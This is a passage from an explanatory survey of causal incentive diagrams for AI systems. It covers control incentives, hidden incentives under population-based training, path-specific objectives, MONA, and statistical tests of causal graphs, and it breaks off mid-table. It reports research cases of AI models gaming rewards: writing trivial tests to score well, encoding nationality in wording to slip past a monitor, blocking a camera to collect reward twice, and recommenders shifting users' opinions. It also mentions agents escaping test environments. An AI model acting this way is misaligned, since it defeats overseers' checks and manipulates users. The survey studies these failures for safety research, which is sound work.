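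Merging nodes can cause false alarms about control incentives. Suppose the decision affects A, and B affects utility, but A doesn't affect B. Neither lies on a path from decision to utility, but a node that combined them would. In the redesigned recommender, influenced opinions affect actual clicks but not predicted ones, so a modeller who drew a single node for "clicks" would restore the path that the redesign removed. Merging can't hide a path, however, so a "no" for the combined node applies to both of its parts. Carey similarly generalises the criterion to sets of variables, so that a graph admits a control incentive on a set exactly when a directed path from decision to utility passes through at least one member.

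Merging variables can give a false assurance about value of information. In the calorie example, physical activity affects both the step count and fitness, but the system observes only the step count. Suppose activity also affects the user's location history. Location history is then worth observing, because it reveals something about activity that the step count misses. If the modeller combines activity and step count into one observed node, activity appears to be observed already, so the diagram wrongly rules out any value in location history.

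Sometimes merging isn't possible. For example, combining the user's original and influenced opinions would create a cycle, because opinions affect the posts and the posts affect opinions.

### Arrows that depend on circumstances

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that relationships that change are hard to express in causal diagrams. One response is to draw every arrow that exists in any circumstance. If none of the extra arrows points into the decision, they can cause only false alarms, so a "no" from the combined diagram is valid in every case.

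But the combined diagram may be too conservative to be useful. Combining the counterfactual oracle's diagrams for heads and tails produces a path from answer to world to reward that neither diagram contains. The design is safe because the arrow from answer to world and the arrow from world to reward never operate together, and a single diagram can't represent this.

Combining groups in one diagram can also produce a cycle. If some families move to be near a school and others attend the nearest one, the arrows between neighbourhood and school run in both directions. The modeller would need to draw a separate diagram for each group or split the variables by date.

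People and other systems may also adapt to a change in the agent's situation, which the standard definition of value of information doesn't allow for. The Working Group points out in its post that an adversary who knows the agent has more information may behave differently, which can leave the agent worse off. The standard definition never gives a negative value, because an agent can always ignore what it sees. The Working Group suggests using single-decision criteria only when no other mechanism adapts to the change.

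### What designers know

In response to concerns that the graph's structure may be unknown, Everitt and colleagues argue that the arrows often follow from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. This argument is strongest for control incentives. A variable can have a control incentive only if it is an ancestor of the reward, so designers can find the candidates by tracing backwards from the reward. If they have listed all the ancestors correctly and influenced opinions are not among them, mistakes elsewhere in the graph don't change the verdict that the agent has no incentive to control those opinions.

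For the redesigned recommender, this means checking what data the click model uses, when the company collected it, and whether the users had already seen recommended posts. These are facts about the company's own system, though they may be scattered across several teams and years of logs.

The reply is weaker for response incentives and value of information, which depend on how the agent's observations relate to the rest of the world. The designers of a grade predictor choose its inputs, but they can't learn from that choice whether wealth affects grades or why families live where they do. Even for recommenders, researchers may have to learn part of the structure from data. *Causal Discovery in Recommender Systems* (2024) builds its graph from prior knowledge and observational data in an open-source dataset, so the graph could be missing arrows where effects nearly cancel.

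Carey considers the graphical criteria most useful when experts know the causal structure but not the exact effects. Experts who know less can't draw the graph, and those with abundant experimental data may not need it because they can measure a property such as counterfactual fairness directly.

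## When the trained system does not match its diagram

Even if a diagram correctly shows what designers meant a system to observe and optimise, the trained system may behave as if the diagram had an extra arrow. This often happens because training involves more optimisation than the designers drew, or because a learned component computes something other than what its node represents.

### Hidden incentives in a short-sighted learner

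A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better, or by changing who its users are and what they like until they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Designers can try to prevent it by making the learner *myopic*, which means training each action only on its immediate result. Changing the users increases only later rewards, and a diagram of the myopic learner has no path from an action to a later reward.

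In the paper's terminology, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. Myopic training hides the incentive to change users but doesn't remove it, because changing them would still improve performance over time. A change to the learning algorithm can therefore reveal the incentive.

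To detect this, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In one, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and gets these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a learner's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. A myopic learner should still defect, so it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

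The other test is a prediction problem. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0, so the best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no variance in the next step. A guess just above 0.5 raises the current expected squared error by about 0.25 and lowers the next step's by the first number's variance. If that variance is above 0.25, the bad guess reduces total error in the long run, but a myopic learner should never make it.

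### What an outer training loop adds

Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed both tests when trained without an outer loop. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning rates, which trains many learners in parallel and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% every T steps. The reward function stayed the same and each learner was still myopic, but learners in large populations often failed both tests. Failures were more common when T was small, because selection happened more often, and when populations were large, because they were more likely to contain a learner that happened to cooperate a lot.

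The outer loop evaluates learners by their score on the last step of the interval. A learner that has been cooperating scores higher on that step because of its own earlier moves, so the outer loop copies it. In effect, the outer loop is a second decision-maker that a diagram of a single learner leaves out, and its objective depends on what the learners did in earlier rounds.

Surprisingly, learners also failed when T was 1, meaning that the outer loop evaluated only one round at a time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and so starts from a better position. If one learner in a cooperating population switches to defection, it scores ½ for one round and the outer loop copies it. From the next round on, it scores −½ while the cooperators still score 0, so the outer loop begins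 to overwrite it.

Two further experiments separated these explanations. In the first, the outer loop instead maximised total reward over the interval, and learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. The second had no outer loop and used myopic Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the better one. A learner that tends to repeat its last action mostly gets −½ for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating, which can make the two actions look equally good. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behaviour. The learner's policy acts as a hidden common cause of its last move and its current one.

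The Q-learning result needed an unusual starting point. The researchers started the learner in the cooperative state and gave it one invented memory of a defection that had gone badly. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that myopic training can fail without an outer loop, but not that it often does.

### Swapping environments

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*. The designers run one copy of the environment per learner and move every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the position of the next learner in that copy, so the outer loop selects less strongly for cooperation.

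In the unit tests, context swapping reduced undesirable behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

One simulated news recommender had ten types of user and ten types of article. By construction, users became more interested in any topic they were shown, and those who liked what they saw visited more often. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At the same accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training once accuracy passed about 60%, and less below that. Testing a weak recommender could therefore have made population-based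 training look harmless.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the drift when combined with population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is unsuited to this setting because the copies of the environment diverge, so a learner moved to another copy may need to behave differently.

### Two harmless objectives and one harmful system

In the unit tests, the missing decision-maker was outside the learner, but it can also be one of the system's own components. In an *actor-critic* system, a standard design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward of each possible action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The action A changes the state S, which determines the reward R. If the critic's prediction for the chosen action is Y, the actor's utility is Y and the critic's is −(R − Y)².

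As Kenton, Kumar and colleagues recount in *Discovering Agents* (2022), Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that a reasonable-looking diagram of this system, which treats the critic as the only agent, gives the wrong answer. The critic's predictions affect its accuracy directly, not through the state or the reward, so the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive on either. But the whole system acts to change the state in ways that raise reward.

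Treating the actor as the agent doesn't help, because the actor's utility is a prediction that the state following the action doesn't affect. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the actor behaves as if it had a control incentive on the state, although it doesn't meet the single-agent definition of one. The missing connection runs through training. If a different state starts to produce high rewards, the critic learns to predict this and the actor changes its behaviour.

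### Finding the agents

Kenton and colleagues propose finding agents by experiment instead of assuming where they are. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

To formalise this, they give every variable V a second node $\tilde V$, its *mechanism*, which determines how V depends on its parents. For a decision, the mechanism is the policy. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ means that changing W's mechanism changes V's when all other mechanisms are held fixed.

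In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three icy squares and chooses to go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also reverse its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side.

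These two responses differ in an important way. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a means. The procedure marks an arrow between mechanisms as *terminal* if it passes two checks:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter cuts off W's effects on everything downstream.
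- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ once the experimenter cuts off V's own downstream effects.

A variable whose mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism has an outgoing terminal arrow is a utility.

For the actor-critic system, the procedure finds two agents. The critic's mechanism responds to the state's mechanism, and the actor's responds to the critic's. The diagram with one agent was therefore wrong, and the single-agent criterion doesn't apply to the correct one. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram, A → S → R, which leaves out the critic and has a single agent. In that diagram, the path criterion gives the expected answer because both the state and the reward lie on a path from the decision to utility.

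They did not prove that this simplification was legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) provides the argument. Changes to the mechanisms of the detailed model must correspond to changes in the coarse one, and both models must then predict the same behaviour. The coarse actor-critic diagram meets this condition, and its single agent maximises reward.

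The paper also proves that, under some technical conditions, a node can be an agent in the coarse model only in a trivial sense if none of its component mechanisms responds to changes elsewhere.

Whether a group behaves like one agent can depend on how its members interact. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens of five countries voting on how much their country should pollute, and tested whether treating each country as a single agent could predict how pollution responds to changes in citizens' preferences. Under median voting, treating countries as agents reduced the prediction error by 88.6% compared with assuming that pollution would not respond. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it increased the error by 9.3%.

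### Mechanisms that respond to each other

Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to the redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. As shown earlier, adding a single arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks restores the recommender's control incentive. Their analysis of the mechanisms shows a problem even without that arrow.

Suppose posts are neutral (D = 0) or polarising (D = 1), and a user's opinion O takes the same value as D after they see the posts. Expected clicks are 0.3 − 0.1D + 0.4O, so polarising posts are slightly less appealing in themselves. A company trains its click predictor on past users, whose opinions had already changed before they clicked. The predictor estimates 0.3 clicks for neutral posts and 0.6 for polarising ones, so the recommender shows polarising posts. If opinions did not respond to posts and O stayed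 at 0, the same training would have produced estimates of 0.3 and 0.2, and the recommender would show neutral posts.

The current user's opinion does not affect predicted clicks, so the diagram correctly has no arrow between them. Yet the recommender chooses polarising posts because they change opinions. The way opinions respond to posts affects the training data, which in turn affects the predictor and the policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism other than a policy responds to another mechanism. A click predictor trained on users already influenced by posts violates this condition.

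The proof that their procedure recovers the correct diagram assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can change each mechanism in any way. The procedure also fails when a human and a robot share a utility, because it treats them as a single agent. It can only label the variables it is given, so if the modeller leaves out the true utility, it labels some of that utility's causes as utilities instead.

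### The proxy objection

The redesigned recommender is meant to predict what users would click if their opinions had not changed. Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), ask how a system could learn this from data in which opinions always change.

Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and tries to maximise what those players spend. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon is the key to winning, and buy it. To stop this manipulation, the designers reward the system for the purchases it would expect if the player's ranking of the weapons had stayed the same.

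In the first version of the example, the opponent has either an ordinary longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is equally good. Both teach the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword changes the player's ranking. With the ranking held at its original value, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it gains nothing from manipulation. It also has no incentive to avoid manipulation, because it now rates both opponents equally and an irrelevant detail could break the tie.

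In the second version, the expensive weapon is a mace. Facing it changes the player's ranking R, but it also teaches the player how to use a mace. Call this knowledge K. Among the players that the system observes, the two always change together:

| | R | K | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has the longsword | 0 | 0 | longsword |
| Opponent has the mace | 1 | 1 | mace |

Suppose the longsword costs 10 and the mace costs 30. The rules "10 + 20R" and "10 + 20K" both fit these observations. The designers then ask the system to predict what spending would have been after a fight with the mace if R had stayed at 0. The first rule gives 10 and the second gives 30. If training produces the second rule, the system will choose the opponent with the mace just as before, using K as a proxy for the variable the designers removed.

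The path criterion is still correct in this example. There is no control incentive on the ranking because no path leads from the decision through the ranking to the new objective. Such a path runs through knowledge (K) instead, as a diagram that included K would show. The system manipulates the ranking anyway because knowledge and ranking change together. The problem resembles Carey's pair of models in which one variable always copies another, except that here the system's own predictor has to select one of the two explanations.

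More varied data would help, since the system could then observe players whose knowledge changed but whose ranking did not. Armstrong and Gorman point out that such players may be very unusual. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on this one person's behavior.

### The reply and the rejoinder

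In reply, the researchers who developed the concept agreed that X can be unsafe even if the agent has no control incentive on it. The agent may influence X as a side effect of pursuing its objective, especially when X and utility are statistically dependent. They argued that the concept still captures an agent's instrumental goals, since controlling X can be a means to utility only if the diagram admits the incentive. They renamed it "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear.

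The reply was that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect. If X carries information about the other variables, the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating X, which defeats the purpose of the redesign. The other side agreed that there might be "some interesting subtleties".

The rejoinder seems right about the second version of the game. An ordinary side effect occurs whether or not the variable matters to the objective, so there is no reason to expect it to go in a harmful direction. In the game, the system picks the mace *because* players who saw it spent more, and they spent more because their ranking had changed. The theorem still holds under the concession, but that doesn't settle whether the manipulation would stop, which is what the designers cared about.

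Another commenter showed that the redesign can work if the predictions are right. In the example, a site offers a reader five links, one at a time, and the reader leaves after declining one. Each cat link has a 50% chance of a click. The first panda link has only a 40% chance, but reading it makes the reader click every later panda link. Showing only panda links gets 2 clicks on average, while showing only cat links gets about 0.97. The redesigned system ignores the change in the reader's opinion, so it predicts only about 0.66 clicks from pandas and shows cats instead. It gets about one click fewer per reader but avoids making readers obsessed with pandas.

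The same commenter considered holding knowledge at its original value, as with the ranking. Each additional variable held fixed removes a possible proxy, but it also makes the system less able to increase purchases. If the designers fixed enough variables, they might as well choose opponents at random.

Armstrong and Gorman prefer to base the counterfactual on a random future event, because nothing the agent can currently observe or affect carries information about it. The coin flip in the counterfactual oracle has this property, unlike a player's ranking.

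### Training on selected paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the idea behind the redesigned recommender into a general training method. The first step is to identify *delicate* variables, such as a person's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

The method uses the same kind of substitution as the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Let Z be the delicate variables and $\bar a$ a default action. The agent chooses its action a to maximise

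$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,]$$

This is the utility the agent would get if it took action a but the delicate variables Z evolved as they would have under the default. Changing Z therefore can't raise the objective. The designers can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, predicting how Z tends to change by itself, or keeping Z at its current value. The redesigned recommender uses the last option.

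In the first experiment, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent trained as if the person would stay on the path takes the long path and earns 1. If it pushes the person by accident, it takes the short path, which is now clear. With a 10% chance of a random action at each step, this agent averages 1.43 points.

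The second experiment used the recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating $Z_{\bar a}$ reduced the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but ended with more of it, because it eventually made the recommender more accurate, and in this simulation accurate recommendations change users more. Context swapping also weakens the incentive without removing it, because learners eventually return to the same copy of the environment.

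Even a recommender that chose topics entirely at random changed users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, *stability*. A delicate variable is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the variable is stable, and they know of no way to prove that it is.

The recommender whose designers penalised complaints shows why stability matters. It polarised users even though it had no control incentive on their opinions, because polarising posts were slightly more appealing in themselves. A path-specific objective does not remove that direct appeal.

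These path-specific effects also generally can't be estimated from experiments when they extend over more than one time step. An experimenter would need to observe what happens when an action changes the ordinary variables while the delicate ones evolve as if the action had never happened. A simulator can calculate this, but designers of a real system must rely on further assumptions. The proxy problem also applies here, as Farquhar and colleagues note, because delicate variables that carry information about utility may change systematically without any incentive.

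### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A second design removes the paths that lead through the future. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent a plan in which an early step looks harmless but sets up a reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. They train each action only on its immediate reward $r^I$ and on an overseer's approval $r^A$, which expresses how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

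$$\max_{a_i}\ \ r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The agent can still learn steps that are useful only later, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful. Applying the path criterion proves that an agent trained this way has control incentives on the current state, reward and approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also has them on all later states and rewards. An agent trained this way can therefore still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

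They compared the two methods in three environments, giving both exactly the same rewards:

- **Writing code.** A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which is scored on those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so it scored well while its programs failed better tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower and its programs were better.
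- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then decides from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.
- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a grid should push one box into a hole. If it first blocks the camera that watches the hole, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The trained agent blocked the camera when optimised over many steps, but not when optimised over one.

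In the loan task, the model trained in the ordinary way learned to hide nationality in its wording. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that penalised mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. Changing only the nationality on the application sharply lowered this model's score but did not affect the MONA model's, which was about as high as possible without using nationality.

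The theorem depends on where approval comes from. In a further experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used the score of its decision as the approval. Optimisation was still limited to one step, but the agent again learned to encode nationality, this time in the tone of its summaries, which influenced the frozen model. The diagram for this version has a path from the action through a simulated future to approval. Designers might easily overlook this path because the approval still arrives immediately after the action.

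An outer loop could have a similar effect. If a team trained a model with MONA but kept whichever version earned the highest total reward, it would select for the long-term plans that the training was supposed to exclude, much as population-based training did in the unit tests.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the box-pushing task. In the data released with the original paper, a neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and collected the double reward in 91.5% of cases, and one trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with a learned one. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

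This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly with a single random seed.

### Systems that do not pursue the drawn objective

A missing path rules out a control incentive even if the agent is not optimal, and Ward and colleagues prove the same for intention. But both results assume that the utility node represents the agent's actual goal.

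Training doesn't guarantee that a system matches its diagram. Suppose a company rewards a recommender for predicted clicks, and during training the posts with the most predicted clicks also get the most actual clicks. A system that pursues actual clicks then does just as well in training as one that pursues predicted clicks. But its true diagram has a path from posts through influenced opinions to its goal, so it may manipulate users once the two measures rank posts differently. The same ambiguity allows training to produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

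Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limitation. MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives an agent to carry out multi-step plans, but a model may already have goals or habits from earlier training. They found a harmless example by accident. In one run of the loan task, they reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the model gained by mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in its wording, probably because earlier training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly. Nobody could have predicted this from a diagram of the loan task. Everitt and colleagues likewise count incentives as only one influence on behaviour, alongside limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment.

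It also matters when the designers change the objective. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to the consequences of actions but the finished policy usually doesn't.

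A diagram with a reward node describes what training selects for. If a company trains a recommender on actual clicks and then disconnects the reward, the diagram of the deployed system has no path from users' opinions to utility. The recommender will still show polarising posts, because its policy has not changed. To change its behaviour, the company would have to retrain it with the new objective.

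Finally, a diagram assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the arrows that leave its decision. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had got out of their test environments, an effect for which a diagram of the test would have had no arrow.

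## Testing a diagram and varying it

A verdict of "no incentive" depends on the arrows a diagram leaves out. Because they built the system, designers can confirm that some of these arrows are rightly missing, and they can check others against data or by experiment. If they are still unsure about an arrow, they can work out how wrong the diagram would have to be for the verdict to change.

### Testing implied independences

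A diagram implies that any two nodes with no arrow between them are independent given some set of other nodes. The diagram for the redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for predicted clicks, has four such pairs.

| Pair without an arrow | Independent given |
|---|---|
| Original opinions, posts | model of opinions |
| Original opinions, predicted clicks | model of opinions and posts |
| Model of opinions, influenced opinions | original opinions and posts |
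| Influenced opinions, predicted clicks | model of opinions and posts |

The last row matters most, because an arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks would restore the incentive to control opinions. The company could test for this arrow by surveying users after they have read their posts. If their answers help forecast the predicted clicks even after accounting for the opinion model and the posts, the diagram is wrong, because either it lacks an arrow or something outside it affects both variables.

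Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. With 1,000 users, a standard test at the 5% level misses a partial correlation of 0.05 about 65% of the time, though with 10,000 users it almost never does. A hidden common cause could also exactly offset a real effect, and then no sample would be large enough for the test to detect it.

Adding arrows can't make a diagram fail these tests, because it only removes independences that the diagram implies. A diagram with an arrow between every pair of nodes, such as the window model, passes on any data. The tests can therefore reveal missing arrows but not unnecessary ones. This suits a designer worried about an unwelcome control incentive, since only a missing arrow can wrongly rule one out. The tests also can't distinguish between diagrams that imply the same independences, such as one in which neighbourhood causes school and one in which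 school causes neighbourhood.

### Which cancellations leave a trace

Cancelling effects sometimes produce a pattern of independences that no graph would produce without a cancellation. An analyst with enough data would then notice that faithfulness had failed. In other cases the pattern fits a wrong graph perfectly, so the failure is undetectable.

*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2006, posted online in 2012) splits the faithfulness assumption into two parts. *Adjacency-faithfulness* requires any two variables joined by an arrow to be dependent given any set of other variables. *Orientation-faithfulness* applies to three variables X, Y and Z when arrows join X to Y and Y to Z, but no arrow joins X to Z. If Y is a collider, X and Z must be dependent given any set that includes Y. Otherwise, they must be dependent given any set that excludes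 Y. If adjacency-faithfulness holds, data can reveal any violation of orientation-faithfulness.

For example, suppose a site shows some users a post and others nothing, and the post is in English or French depending on the user's language. Users click equally often on either version. Language affects what the user sees, which affects clicks, but language and clicks are independent, both overall and given what the user sees. In a faithful graph, the overall independence requires what the user sees to be a collider, while the conditional independence requires it not to be one. No faithful graph fits both, so the analyst knows that something is wrong.

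Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, discuss a well-known example about birth control pills. The pills increase a blood-clotting chemical, which promotes thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. Suppose the two effects cancelled exactly. Whether anyone could detect this would depend on what they had measured:

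- **With both the chemical and pregnancy measured**, pills and thrombosis are independent at the outset and also independent given the two intermediate variables. As in the language example, no graph is faithful to both facts.
- **With only pregnancy measured**, the route through the chemical becomes a direct arrow from pills to thrombosis. As in the window example, a wrong graph then fits the data perfectly: pills → pregnancy ← thrombosis.

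In the second case, an arrow joins each pair of the three variables. Spirtes and Zhang describe the 2008 paper's general result, which is that every violation of faithfulness is detectable if no cancellation occurs within such a triangle. The result also assumes *minimality*, meaning that removing any arrow from the true graph would contradict the data.

The recommender's critical arrow would complete a triangle of posts, influenced opinions and predicted clicks, so an algorithm that uses only independences could miss the arrow if effects cancel out. But every wrong three-node graph that would then fit the data has an arrow from predicted clicks to another node. The company can rule these graphs out if it knows that predicted clicks affect neither the posts nor the user in the same round.

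Knowing the order of events helps more generally. *Local independence* means that one process's past does not help predict another's immediate future, given the history of the rest. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (2023) proves that, for graphs of this relation, minimality alone makes every violation of faithfulness detectable. But detecting them again requires unlimited data, and slow or incomplete measurements can easily miss such relations, as Kennaway's controllers show.

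### Isolating an arrow by experiment

Zhang and Spirtes define a direct cause by an ideal experiment. X is a direct cause of Y if, for some values x, x′ and s,

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x,\,S=s))\neq P(Y\mid do(X=x',\,S=s))$$

where S contains all the other variables in the model. The experimenter holds every other route fixed, changes X alone and measures Y. One setting s that reveals a difference is enough to prove that the arrow exists. Proving its absence would require checking every setting, of which there are 1,024 if S contains ten yes-or-no variables.

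In the window example, opening the window had a direct effect of −0.5 on the room's temperature and an effect of +0.49 through the heating. An experimenter who opens the window on randomly chosen days measures the total effect, −0.01. If they first lock the heating at constant power, they measure the direct effect, −0.5.

The difference in cost is very large. Suppose the experimenter compares two groups of n trials each, and individual measurements have standard deviation σ. For a 95% confidence interval to extend Δ on either side of the estimate, the experimenter needs

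$$n\approx 7.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With σ = 1, this is about 31 trials per group for Δ = 0.5 and about 77,000 for Δ = 0.01. If there is no effect, having an 80% chance of ruling out effects of size Δ in both directions takes about 2.7 times as many trials.

For an outcome between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so an interval of ±0.01 takes at most about 19,200 trials per group. To use the bound εR to keep an incentive below a given level, an analyst has to measure effects as small as that level divided by R, so the number of trials grows with the square of R. In the shutdown example, where R was about 10,000 units of reward, keeping the incentive below one unit would take about 192 million trials per group.

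### How strong an omitted cause would have to be

When nobody can run the experiment, researchers can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong an omitted common cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls a study of smoking and lung cancer by Cornfield and colleagues the first and arguably most successful use of this method. They asked whether a hidden trait that both led people to smoke and gave them cancer could explain the association. The trait would have needed an implausibly strong relation to smoking, so they concluded that smoking must be part of the cause.

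Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, give a general version. Suppose an outcome is RR times as common in one group as in another. Let a be the largest factor by which any value of the omitted cause is more common in the first group, and b the largest factor by which the omitted cause raises the risk of the outcome. It can explain away the whole association only if

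$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}\ \ge\ RR$$

For example, if users shown polarising posts are twice as likely to hold extreme opinions afterwards, a hidden cause with a = b could fully explain this only if both were at least about 3.4. Cornfield argued that a must be at least RR, because the left-hand side never exceeds a, however large b is.

For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) measure the strength of an omitted cause by the share of remaining variation that it explains. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) credits them with the first formal treatment that makes no parametric assumptions about the omitted cause. If it explains a share $R_X^2$ of the remaining variation in X and $R_Y^2$ of that in Y, it can distort the estimated effect of X on Y by

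$$\sqrt{\frac{R_Y^2\,R_X^2}{1-R_X^2}}\ \cdot\ \frac{s_Y}{s_X}$$

where $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the standard deviations that remain after accounting for the measured variables (and, for Y, for X itself). The *robustness value* is the smallest share that, if equal for both, would reduce the estimate to zero. For a partial correlation of 0.1, it is about 9.6%. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025), which extends the idea to survival times, treats a value near 0 as a sign of a fragile conclusion and a value near 1 as a sign of a robust one. Readers without the raw data can use a simpler method from Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, which needs only a published estimate and its confidence interval.

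Researchers usually use these methods to check whether an apparent effect is real, but the same formula can be used to check whether a "no incentive" verdict misses a hidden effect. Suppose the company finds no association between influenced opinions and predicted clicks, given the opinion model and the posts. An omitted cause that explained 5% of the remaining variation in both the opinions and the clicks could hide an effect of about 0.05 (in units of $s_Y/s_X$). The company could judge whether 5% is plausible by comparing it with the share explained by causes it has measured.

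In 2019, Cinelli and colleagues extended sensitivity analysis from single regressions to arbitrary linear causal graphs. The analyst assumes a strength for an omitted arrow or common cause, and an algorithm determines which effects can then be calculated from the data. The result is still the size of an effect, so the analyst has to combine it with the stakes to bound an incentive.

### Counting changed conclusions

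Peters and Bühlmann's *structural intervention distance* counts the pairs of variables for which an assumed graph would lead an analyst to calculate the wrong effect of one on the other. A more obvious way to compare two graphs is to count the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one into the other, but a single added arrow may change several causal conclusions or none. Adding a superfluous arrow to the true graph gives a structural intervention distance of 0 because the analyst adjusts for one unnecessary variable and still calculates the effects correctly.

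This is closer to what incentive analysis needs, but it doesn't count the right conclusions. If the recommender's diagram wrongly omits the arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks, the distance is 2. The two errors are in the effects of predicted clicks on influenced opinions and on original opinions. The analyst would still calculate the effect of influenced opinions on predicted clicks correctly, because the calculation uses the data and doesn't assume that a missing path means no effect.

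A measure of the distance between two diagrams' incentives would count the verdicts that differ between them. Two of the four arrows that one could add to the redesigned recommender's diagram change no verdicts, so they would add nothing to this distance. Nobody appears to have developed such a measure for influence diagrams in general.

### Conclusions under deliberately wrong graphs

Several papers from 2026 change the assumed graph to see how this affects the conclusions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate the range of effects that an action could have, given a dataset and a graph. They separate the part of this range that more data might eliminate from the part that would probably remain.

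In the test, an action affects an outcome, and a hidden cause affects both. The data also include two *instruments*, variables that influence the action and affect the outcome only through it. The true effect of the action on the outcome is 0.236. The wrong graphs contain false arrows from one or both instruments directly to the outcome.

| Assumed graph | Possible effects | Part that more data would probably not eliminate |
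|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.01 to 0.41 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
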